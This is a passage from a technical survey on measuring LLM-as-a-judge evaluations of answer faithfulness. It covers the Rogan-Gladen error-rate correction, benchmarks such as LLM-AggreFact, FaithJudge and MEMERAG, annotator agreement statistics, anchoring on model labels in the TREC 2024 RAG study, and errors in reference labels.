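A developer who counted the flags in the second collection would report an error rate of 13.75%, when the truth is 5%. The flags include 85% of the unfaithful answers and 10% of the faithful ones. If e is the true error rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of answers flagged is

o = r × e + f × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (o − f) / (r − f)

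Here, that is (13.75 − 10) / (85 − 10), or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The paper writes the formula in terms of correct answers instead of errors, but the two forms are equivalent.

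By the same formula, the uncorrected share of answers this judge flags overstates the true error rate when that rate is below 40% and understates it when it is above 40%. Using the uncorrected share also makes differences between generators look smaller. If a new generator's true error rate is 3% instead of 5%, the share flagged falls only from 13.75% to 12.25%, so a 40% reduction in errors looks like an 11% reduction.

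A developer has to estimate r and f from answers that people have labelled, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in f can greatly change the estimated error rate. With the same 13.75% of answers flagged, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives an estimated error rate of 7.5%, while a false-alarm rate of 12% gives 2.4%. If f were 14%, the formula would give a negative number. An estimate of f from 100 faithful answers has a standard error of about three points, so it could take any of these values.

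Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than ten points wide. That is still far too wide to tell 5% from 3%. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer contributes most to the uncertainty. For a reliable generator, that will usually be the faithful answers, which determine f.

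The correction is less accurate with a weak judge. As r and f get closer together, the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies any error in the estimates. If they are equal, the judge's flags carry no information about the error rate.

The correction can also mislead when the labelled answers come from a different generator. It allows errors to be more or less common in the labelled sample than in use, but the judge must have the same recall (r) and false-alarm rate (f) in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions, where judges marked answers from two models as correct or incorrect. In biology, the difference between r and f for one judge, Gemma 4 31B, was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of rates for both models could produce a confidence interval that firmly supported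 the wrong model as the more accurate. In mathematics, where the rates were more similar, the correction worked reasonably well.

An alternative, PPI++, starts from the error rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's flag rates on that sample and on the full collection. Fiedler found it steadier with weak judges, but it needs labelled answers from each generator. Taking r and f from a published benchmark would avoid this labelling, but it is unsafe because they vary too much between datasets. Across the eleven datasets that Hobbs and Hinson used, their system's recall ranged from 58% to 93% and its false-alarm rate from 4% to 40%.

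### LLM-AggreFact

Those eleven datasets make up the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which Tang and colleagues introduced with ten datasets and later extended with RAGTruth. Each item is a document, a claim (usually one sentence) and a human label of supported or unsupported. The claims come from summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, from search engines' answers, from models' step-by-step reasoning, and, in WiCE, from human writers. Partly supported claims count as unsupported, and contradictions have no separate label.

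Tang and colleagues left out HaluEval and another dataset with planted errors because they wanted mistakes that models make on their own. They also left out a set of model-written biographies because its annotators may have checked the claims against different articles than a detector would see. Many of its labels looked wrong for a test of whether the articles support the claims.

A judge's overall score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. RAGTruth contains 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims but has the same weight as AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims. Detecting one more or one fewer of those 57 changes the overall score by 0.08 points.

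Hobbs and Hinson report an average of 79.51 for GauntletScore, a system they sell, which splits each claim into parts and combines the verdicts of up to three models. The best average on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026 was 79.45, from Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore would have come second if it had missed one more claim in AggreFact-CNN. Hobbs and Hinson treat the two as tied, since their 95% interval runs from 78.47 to 80.53. The leaderboard's top five are all decision models, and their averages are within one point of each other. On a tenth of the claims, a general-purpose frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson do not name scored 79.6 by itself, while GauntletScore scored 80.0.

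The top scores have risen slowly. GPT-4 averaged 75.3 on the original ten datasets in 2024. In April 2026, *ThinknCheck* (2026) reported 78.1 for a model with only a billion parameters, slightly above MiniCheck-7B's 77.4. The current leader averages 79.45, but that includes RAGTruth, one of the easier datasets. Without it, the leader averages 78.4, about three points above GPT-4. WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA account for two-thirds of that gain. On ExpertQA, which has answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2 and the leader scores 60.4. Models have improved greatly in other ways since 2024, so some of the remaining errors are probably reasonable disagreements with the labels.

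LLM-AggreFact also scores single claims, but developers often need a verdict on a whole answer. GauntletScore wrongly flags 15% of the supported RAGTruth claims. If those mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in 56% of fully faithful five-sentence answers. The real figure is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same answers. Even so, a judge that scores well on single sentences could reject many faithful answers.

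### FaithJudge and labelled answers to the same passage

Before a judge grades a summary, FaithJudge shows it other models' summaries of the same article, with the spans that people marked as errors and the labels they gave them. FaithBench has ten summaries of every article, so Tamber and colleagues could show the judge nine and have it grade the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the clearly labelled summaries was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge that saw no annotations.

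They also applied the method to the three RAGTruth tasks. The table shows o3-mini's balanced accuracy when it uses the FACTS Grounding prompt and when it uses FaithJudge. The FaithBench figures in this table count benign and questionable summaries as unfaithful.

| Dataset | FACTS prompt | FaithJudge | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% | 12.4 |
| RAGTruth business overviews | 75.1% | 85.1% | 10.0 |
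| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% | 4.6 |
| RAGTruth questions | 81.6% | 85.4% | 3.8 |

With more annotated summaries, the judge caught many more errors and raised slightly more false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, however, did no better with the annotations (60.8%) than with the FACTS prompt alone (60.9%).

The annotations could help the judge in two ways. They show it how strict the annotators were, which might also help it with other articles. They also show it mistakes that are easy to make about this article. If the annotators marked an error in one summary for putting Disclosure's song on James Taylor's album, the judge only has to notice the same mistake in the next one. Showing the judge annotated summaries of different articles would help to separate the two effects.

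A new passage has no labels, so the second kind of help is unavailable and much of the gain might disappear. For a developer monitoring live answers, the relevant figure is therefore closer to 68.8% than to 84.0%, at least for passages as difficult as FaithBench's. FaithJudge is better suited to a leaderboard, where every new generator responds to the same passages and one round of human labelling can be reused for years. Its ranking of the ten FaithBench generators differed from the human ranking on 6 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard. Even on a leaderboard, the annotations will help less if newer generators make mistakes that none of the labelled summaries contain.

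### Scoring marked spans

A judge can flag an unfaithful answer for the wrong reason, for instance by objecting to a sentence that the passage supports. One way to detect this is to have the judge mark the unsupported words, then compare those words with the ones that people marked. But there are many ways to score the overlap.

Take the answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, "It opened in March 1932 and carries trains as well as cars". Suppose the annotator marked "carries trains as well as cars" and the judge marked only "trains". Both found the same problem, but the judge's score could be almost anything:

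| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match of the whole span | 0 |
| Shared characters as a share of all characters that either marked | 0.20 |
| F1 over words | 0.29 |
| F1 over characters | 0.33 |
| F1 over sentences | 1.00 |

If the annotator had marked only "trains", every score would be 1.00. In the example from Belikova and Rykov, one prediction's score similarly ranges from 0.27 to 1.00.

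People who mark spans don't agree on the boundaries. Belikova and Rykov used Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps several annotators' marks for each answer, and scored each annotator against the majority of the others, as if that person were a detector. The annotators averaged 0.65 on character F1 and 0.29 on exact match. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 may therefore do about as well as a person.

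Belikova and Rykov propose another metric, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit when the predicted words lie inside the region annotators marked. The judge that marked "trains" would score 1.00. This is sensible if annotators tend to mark whole clauses, but it is easy to exploit: a judge that marks a single character inside every reference span also scores 1.00, although it covers only 3% of the reference text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the metric together with one that measures overlap.

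### Single answers or pairs?

Single-answer grading suits monitoring, where the developer usually has only one answer to check and wants to block bad answers or track the error rate over time. Pairwise grading suits a choice between two generators, because the judge can notice a difference too small to change a pass into a fail. But pairwise grading doesn't measure the error rate, so a generator could win 90% of its comparisons and still be unfaithful in half its answers if its rival is worse. A single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how serious an error is, so an answer with a trivial error can get the same fail as one that is mostly invented.

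Win rates from paired comparisons also need correction because, as Fiedler points out, a judge's mistakes bias them in the same way as error rates. If people prefer generator A's answer in 60% of pairs and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever answer they prefer, A's measured win rate will be 56%.

Single verdicts can be turned into choices without a second test by picking whichever answer the judge passes. Suppose the judge with 85% recall and 10% false alarms grades one faithful and one unfaithful answer to the same question. If its mistakes are independent, it passes only the faithful one 76.5% of the time and only the unfaithful one 1.5% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, it passes both or flags both, so its verdicts don't favor either answer. Tossing a coin for those cases would raise its accuracy to 87.5%, the same as its balanced accuracy, but this figure is not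 comparable with a pairwise judge's consistent accuracy.

Numerical scores break most of the ties, but a judge that ranks answers well within each passage may not score them consistently across passages. Suppose its support scores are 0.9 for the faithful answer and 0.8 for the unfaithful one on an easy passage, and 0.4 and 0.3 on a hard one. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the faithful answers from the unfaithful ones, and the area under the ROC curve is only 0.75.

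Conversely, a judge could have a large area under the curve but do no better than guessing on pairs of answers to the same passage. This could happen if the generator made most of its mistakes on long passages and the judge gave answers lower scores only because their passages were long.

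## How far do people agree on whether an answer is faithful?

In most judge benchmarks, the reference label is one person's verdict or the majority verdict of a few people, and others might have decided differently. If people often disagree, a judge can be marked wrong for verdicts that many careful readers would accept. Benchmark builders therefore usually have two or more people label some of the same answers and report how closely the labels match.

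### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. It can be high by luck. If two people each passed 93% of answers at random, without reading them, they would still agree on 87%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar statistic for three or more people.

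Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can also treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

Both statistics depend on how common errors are. The table shows two invented sets of 100 answers. In both sets, each person flags five answers that the other passes. The last row gives Gwet's AC1, a variant of kappa that stays high when nearly all the answers get the same label.

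| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both people pass | 45 | 88 |
| Both people flag | 45 | 2 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Researchers sometimes dismiss a low value like the 0.23 as an artefact. For *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from a RAG system on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78 and alpha was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the narrow range of ratings, not to real disagreement. Two people who gave each answer the same rating would get an alpha of 1, provided the ratings varied between answers, so the paper is wrong to add that even perfectly consistent raters would score near zero.

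A low kappa or alpha is still informative in these cases. In the right-hand column, at least one person flagged 12 answers, but both flagged only two of them. The two people agree that most answers are faithful but not on which ones aren't, and the judge's job is to find those. The AC1 of 0.89 doesn't reveal this disagreement. No statistic can show whether people recognise errors when the sample contains hardly any. Kappa is also uninformative when one annotator flags nothing. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), an annotator judged every statement to be supported, so kappa is zero however many statements the other annotator flags.

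### The TREC 2024 support study

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups submit systems for the same task. In 2024 it added a track on RAG. The systems answered questions from Bing's search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and were supposed to cite passages for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's human judges with GPT-4o on 45 submissions and 36 topics.

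Each judgement was about one sentence paired with the first passage it cited. "Full support" meant the passage supported everything in the sentence, "partial support" meant it supported some of it, and "no support" meant it supported none. On 22 topics, people judged 6,742 pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they judged 4,165 pairs with GPT-4o's label in front of them, which they could keep or change.

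| Label | People, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | People, label shown | GPT-4o, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 | 1,812 | 2,045 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 | 1,076 | 1,330 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 | 1,277 | 790 |

The labels matched exactly on 56% of the pairs that people judged from scratch and on 72.1% of those where they saw GPT-4o's label. Thakur and colleagues give only percentages for this comparison, but kappa follows from their counts. For the from-scratch pairs, chance agreement is

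P_e = 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.339

and so

κ = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33

The same calculation gives 0.57 for the pairs with the label shown. Neither kappa is a published result of the study.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the person. When they disagreed on the from-scratch pairs, GPT-4o gave the higher label about 70% of the time. The most common disagreement, at 15.1% of all pairs, was "partial support" from GPT-4o and "no support" from the person. This disagreement doesn't matter for a judge that must pass or fail a sentence, because a partly supported sentence is also unfaithful. If only full support counts as a pass, the published figures imply that people and GPT-4o agreed on about 74% of the from-scratch pairs (a kappa of 0.47) and 82% of the others (0.65). The three-level scale therefore understates how much they agreed on faithfulness.

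The 56% figure is hard to judge because the main comparison has only one human label per pair, so it doesn't show how often two NIST judges would have agreed with each other. The 2025 track used the same three labels but replaced GPT-4o with the open model GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model and the human assessors ranked the competing systems similarly, which is a looser test than matching labels sentence by sentence.

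### When people can see the model's label

Agreement was 16 points higher when people saw GPT-4o's label. The two conditions used different topics, which may explain part of the difference. If the topics were equally difficult, seeing the label removed more than a third of the disagreements.

The higher agreement with GPT-4o could reflect better judgments. Someone who sees a label of "full support" might go back to the passage and find a line they had missed. But people may also defer to the label because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Someone who accepted every suggestion would agree with GPT-4o 100% of the time and add no information. Agreement rises in both cases, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

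When people were shown GPT-4o's label instead of judging from scratch, disagreements between "partial support" and "no support" fell from 15.1% of pairs to about 8.5%. The most serious disagreements, where GPT-4o's label was full support and the person's was no support, did not fall (5.9% from scratch and 6.3% with the label shown). People seem to have deferred to GPT-4o mostly on borderline cases, where deferring is easiest, and kept their own view on the starkest ones.

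A controlled experiment on a different task shows how strong anchoring can be. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to tag quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's tags that a majority of annotators chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but most groups of them felt more confident.

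Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against the labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose about as much when people saw its suggestions. Only the labels had changed, so a benchmark labeled with a model's suggestions would greatly overstate how well that model matches people's independent views. The effect is probably smaller when trained assessors check a sentence against a passage, because these labelers were crowdworkers and tagging themes is more subjective.

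Anchoring also affects agreement between people. If everyone sees the same suggestion and tends to accept it, they will agree with one another more, and the benchmark will look more reliable. The simplest precaution is to hide the model's verdict. *CrossHallu* (2026) hid GPT-4o's labels from the expert who checked them, and the two agreed on 91.1% of the items, with a kappa of 0.82. Those items concerned hallucinations in a broader sense than faithfulness, but the figure does compare two separate opinions.

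### A third judge for the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues also tried to find out who was right when people and GPT-4o disagreed. They sampled 15 disagreements per topic, 537 pairs in total, and had an independent person judge each one from scratch.

| How people first judged the pairs | Third judge matched the NIST judge | Third judge matched GPT-4o | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% (κ = −0.03) | 51% (κ = 0.29) | 18% |
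| With GPT-4o's label shown | 37% (κ = 0.07) | 52% (κ = 0.27) | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. However, the kappa of −0.03 between two people comes mostly from the sampling, so it does not show that human labels are worthless. The NIST judge and GPT-4o had given different labels to every pair in the sample, so the third judge could match at most one of them each time. If the two were equally good and the third judge always chose one of their labels, each would match the third judge 50% of the time, with a kappa of only about 0.25.

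Agreement across all the pairs must have been much higher, because the third judge would presumably have confirmed most of the labels on which the first two agreed. If the third judge had confirmed nine-tenths of those labels, they would have matched GPT-4o on about 73% of all the from-scratch pairs and the NIST judges on about 64%. GPT-4o's lead would then be 9 points instead of 20.

With this many pairs, GPT-4o's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on the standards of one lenient person. That person gave "full support" to half of the disputed pairs, while the NIST judges had given "no support" to 47% of them. A lenient third judge will tend to agree with the more lenient party, regardless of which party read the passages more carefully. Marking every disputed from-scratch pair "full support" without reading it would have matched GPT-4o on about 36% of them and the NIST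 judges on about 24%.

The pairs where people saw GPT-4o's label and rejected it are perhaps more informative, because one might expect people to do that only when they were sure. The third judge still agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them. Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt as GPT-4o, agreed with it even more strongly. This is weak evidence for GPT-4o's labels, though, because both models gave "partial support" to about half of the disputed pairs and may just share a tendency to choose that label.

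Some of the disagreements came from mistakes rather than different standards. One passage states that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, and a NIST judge gave "no support" to a sentence that repeats it. Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and suspect that they sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave "partial support" to a sentence that only shared the passage's theme. Clearer instructions can help when people apply different rules to the same text, but wouldn't do much to stop them from overlooking part of it.

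### MEMERAG and what guidelines do

Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) put a great deal of work into the annotation instructions for *MEMERAG*, a judge benchmark in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Its questions come from a dataset that native speakers wrote in their own languages, because translated text tends to be simpler and may not reflect what speakers of a language ask. Five models answered the questions from Wikipedia passages, and native-speaking annotators labelled 2,322 sentences from 250 answers per language.

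In the first pilot, three annotators checked ten English answers using a list of seven mistake types, and they agreed very little. A second round cut the list to three types, but AC1 was still only 0.45. After studying the disagreements, Cruz Blandón and colleagues added a label for sentences that are "challenging to determine" and separated the main verdict (supported or not) from ten finer labels that explain it. They numbered the finer labels because annotators could misread the names. They also had annotators follow a flow chart so that everyone went through the same decisions. AC1 on the main verdict then reached 0.81.

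The rise in agreement from 0.45 to 0.81 probably overstates how much the flow chart helped. The lower figure comes from a task in which annotators had to name the type of mistake, while the higher one counts only the main verdict, which is easier to agree on. The annotators also had more practice by then. Agreement on the finer labels stayed low, with an AC1 between 0.33 and 0.53 in the benchmark's larger agreement sample. Cruz Blandón and colleagues read this as a sign that some of the subjectivity cannot be removed.

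Their headline agreement figures come from ten answers per language, or between 13 and 31 sentences. The larger sample has 150 answers per language and five annotators, who could not choose "challenging to determine":

| Language | AC1, 3 annotators (sentences) | AC1, 5 annotators (sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 (13) | 0.83 (226) |
| German | 0.84 (31) | 0.75 (272) |
| Spanish | 0.91 (20) | 0.91 (276) |
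| French | 0.89 (23) | 0.72 (370) |
| Hindi | 0.89 (17) | 0.91 (208) |

The average falls from 0.89 to 0.82. The second figure is still good, and it is more trustworthy because it rests on about 13 times as many sentences. However, Llama 3 70B picked out the sentences in the passages that might support each claim, and the annotators saw these highlighted, which may have raised both the quality of the labels and the agreement. Highlighting saves time on long passages, but if Llama missed the relevant line, the annotators might all have missed it too, and so agreed with one another.

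Cruz Blandón and colleagues also gave the guidelines to four judges. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

| Judge | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Guidelines | Guidelines and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 61.4% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7% | 68.8% | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.0% | 59.9% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
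| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 61.6% |

GPT-4o mini gained 12 points from the guidelines, which almost closed its gap with Qwen. Without the guidelines, Qwen would have looked like a much better judge, in large part because its default standard happened to be closer to the annotators'.

In English, going by the published error counts, GPT-4o mini caught 26% of the unsupported sentences with the plain prompt and 57% with the guidelines. The share of supported sentences it wrongly rejected also rose, from 7% to 17%. Many of the new false alarms were sentences that people had accepted as logical conclusions from the passage. The guidelines allow whatever a reader can infer directly from the passages, but they also list eight reasons to reject a sentence, and GPT-4o mini apparently applied the list more strictly than the annotators did. Even with written rules, people and judges still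 have to decide how far an inference may go.

Agreement in other projects varies widely. Two experts who checked 50 answers for *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a kappa of 0.93. Valjakka and colleagues report 0.81 on 300 answers, which people compared with short reference answers instead of passages. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.46 for TRIVIA+, which has long contexts and answers chosen because they were likely to be wrong. Agreement seems to be high on short, clear material and much lower on material that tests a judge properly. The exact figures are unreliable because the samples are small. For the 99 TriviaQA answers in Valjakka and colleagues' set, kappa is 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.94.

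### Claims that need outside knowledge

One known source of disagreement is how much outside knowledge a reader may use. For example, a news article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus "became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963", and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans can confirm this from the article because they know that the winner gets a green jacket, but other readers can't.

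*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives such claims the separate label mentioned earlier, called "Out-Dependent". Its benchmark, VeriGray, has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of FaithBench passages. Newer models such as GPT-5 wrote some of the summaries. Annotators who used the label had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing information. About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. Fewer than 1% had ambiguous wording.

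The label ought to raise agreement, because people no longer have to force these sentences into "faithful" or "unfaithful", but VeriGray gives no agreement statistic to show whether it does. Two graduate students in natural language processing did the labelling, with the second reviewing the first's work. The label also creates new borderline cases, because annotators must decide whether a fact is outside knowledge or just part of understanding English, and whether a claim they can't find on the web is invented or merely obscure.

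A rough calculation shows how much these sentences could lower agreement. Suppose that two people must label each sentence "faithful" or "unfaithful", that they each toss a coin for the Out-Dependent 9%, and that they agree on everything else. Their kappa would be 0.86, so outside knowledge alone can't explain a figure as low as the 0.46 for TRIVIA+, unless such claims are far more common there. But the problem may be growing, because as generators make fewer plain mistakes, cases on which reasonable people differ make up more of what is left to judge. In GPT-5's summaries, only about 6% of the sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.67 for those summaries.

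People can also agree with one another and still break the rule they are supposed to apply. In one example, the passage says that it is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators marked the summary's sentence as consistent. VeriGray's annotators labelled it Out-Dependent, because a reader has to know when the prize began to work out the year. Prompted judges also mostly misclassified VeriGray's Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. The main scores exclude such sentences, so GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 82.5% does not measure how it treats them.

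### Is human agreement a ceiling for judges?

A judge can agree with people's labels more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose two people each label 90% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 81% of answers and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect judge would agree with either of them on 90%, and with the majority verdict of three such people on 97%. Errors in the reference labels therefore limit an accurate judge's score, and combining several people's labels can remove many of those errors.

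Published "upper bounds" can therefore be too low. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the bound for a task as the average agreement between one person's labels and the group's combined labels, which would be 91% for the three people in the example. The paper warns that a model may exceed these bounds because they are only estimates, but in this example a perfect judge would exceed the bound by six points even without estimation error.

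Models sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 labelling tasks from social science. On the seven tasks where people agreed least, the average alpha between people was 0.28, and for all but one of the models, alpha with people was between 0.29 and 0.44. On the other seven, the average between people was 0.61, and the same models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

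Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, made the comparison for answers from RAG systems. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and so did 54 judges. This tests whether an answer is correct, not whether it is faithful to the passages. The three people had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. For each judge, Han and colleagues averaged its kappa with the three people and computed

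z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They also required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average scores. Twenty-three judges qualified as human-like and four as super-consistent.

These categories are uncertain because three people form only three pairs, and a standard deviation from three values is a very rough estimate. The kappas are easier to interpret. The highest, 0.813 for Mixtral 8x22B, is practically the same as the 0.801 between people, while GPT-4o scored 0.728. So the best judges agreed with a person about as well as another person would. It's also unclear why a grader should be human-like if that means reproducing individual people's inconsistency. Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent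 judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

A judge can agree with people by being right or by making the same mistakes, so agreement alone doesn't show how accurate it is. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, with two possible labels, a judge's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if it is right more than half the time on the items where the human label is wrong. Correcting a wrong label counts as a disagreement and repeating it counts as an agreement, so when corrections are more common, the agreement rate is lower than the judge's true accuracy.

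Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and a judge agrees with 85% of all the labels. Its true accuracy is 89% if it is right on 70% of the mislabelled items, but 79% if it is right on only 20% of them. A judge could plausibly be right on most of the mislabelled items when people's mistakes are oversights, since a model is unlikely to skip the same line. This is doubtful for claims like the one about the Booker Prize, which a judge and an annotator may both accept because they know they are true.

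Both results assume that a correct label exists. When people disagree because the rule doesn't settle the case, the limit is real, since no single verdict can match two people who chose opposite labels. Cruz Blandón and colleagues suggest comparing how several people's labels on an item are spread with how a judge's repeated verdicts on it are spread. A judge that gave split verdicts on the green jacket would then match a split panel, instead of being marked right or wrong against the majority label.

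Some researchers ask only whether a model judge could replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to datasets in which different people labelled different items. The adapted test repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item and replaces one of them with the model's. The replacement is justified if agreement within the panel doesn't get worse. This is useful for someone who wants to label data more cheaply, but a model that misread items the same way the human labellers did would pass easily.

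The evidence on faithfulness itself is mixed. On the disputed TREC pairs, the third judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the NIST judges, but in two other tests the language-model judge agreed with people less closely than they agreed with each other. The two experts in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* gave scores that correlated at 0.96 with each other but only a little above 0.77 with RAGAS running on GPT-5.1. In *ragR*, AC1 between another version of RAGAS and the annotators was between 0.885 and 0.926, slightly below the agreement between the annotators. Where trained people agree this closely, a judge's disagreements with them are more likely to be the judge's mistakes.

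## How many reference labels are wrong, and does correcting them change which judge looks best?

Benchmarks count a judge's verdict as an error when it differs from the reference label, even if the label is wrong. Labels go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

A reference label may be wrong because the annotator made a mistake. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The dataset labels the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent with the passage. A second careful reader can simply correct such a label.

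An item may also have two defensible answers, like the summary about Jack Nicklaus and the green jacket. Neither answer is a mistake, so the benchmark builder has to remove the item, write a rule for choosing between the answers, or give the item a separate label, as VeriGray does.

Finally, the labels may answer a different question from the one the judge was asked. If annotators had checked whether the answers about the Sydney Harbour Bridge were true, they would have passed the one that mentions trains. A judge asked about faithfulness should flag that answer, but the benchmark would count this as an error. Correcting individual labels doesn't help, because each one is accurate for the question the annotators were asked. The builder has to change the judge's instructions or collect new labels.

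### Random slips and shared mistakes

Random slips lower the scores of good judges but don't usually change their order. Suppose 9% of the labels are wrong and a judge is right about 95% of the answers, with no connection between its mistakes and the annotators'. With only two possible labels, the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.869

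If 9% of the reference labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time would score about 87%, and even a perfect judge would score only 91%. A weaker judge that is right 90% of the time would score 82.8%, so the gap between the two imperfect judges shrinks from 5 points to 4.1. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

Labeling mistakes distort a judge's measured recall more when unfaithful answers are rare. If 500 of 10,000 answers are unfaithful, and annotators mislabel 9% of the faithful answers and 9% of the unfaithful ones, they will call 1,310 answers unfaithful, of which 855 are actually faithful. A perfect judge would flag only 455 of the 1,310, so its measured recall would be 35%.

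Correcting the labels can reverse the order of two judges when one of them tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. The table shows two imaginary judges and 1,000 answers, 90 of them mislabelled.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 910 correctly labelled answers | 865 | 870 |
| Right about the 90 mislabelled answers | 85 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Measured accuracy | 87% | 94% |

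Judge B is six points worse but appears seven points better, because it makes 70 of the same mistakes as the annotators. This could happen if B and the annotators both rely on knowledge from outside the passages, as in the Booker Prize example.

### Label errors in four older datasets

Nahum and colleagues checked 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE for label errors. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, judged every item under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities into one verdict. Two of the researchers then separately reviewed the items where this verdict contradicted the label, without seeing either, and afterwards discussed the items they disagreed on.

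| Dataset | Task | Models contradicted the label | Label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The original annotators of the first three datasets agreed fairly well, with a kappa or alpha of about 0.7, so a dataset can have this level of agreement and still contain many wrong labels.

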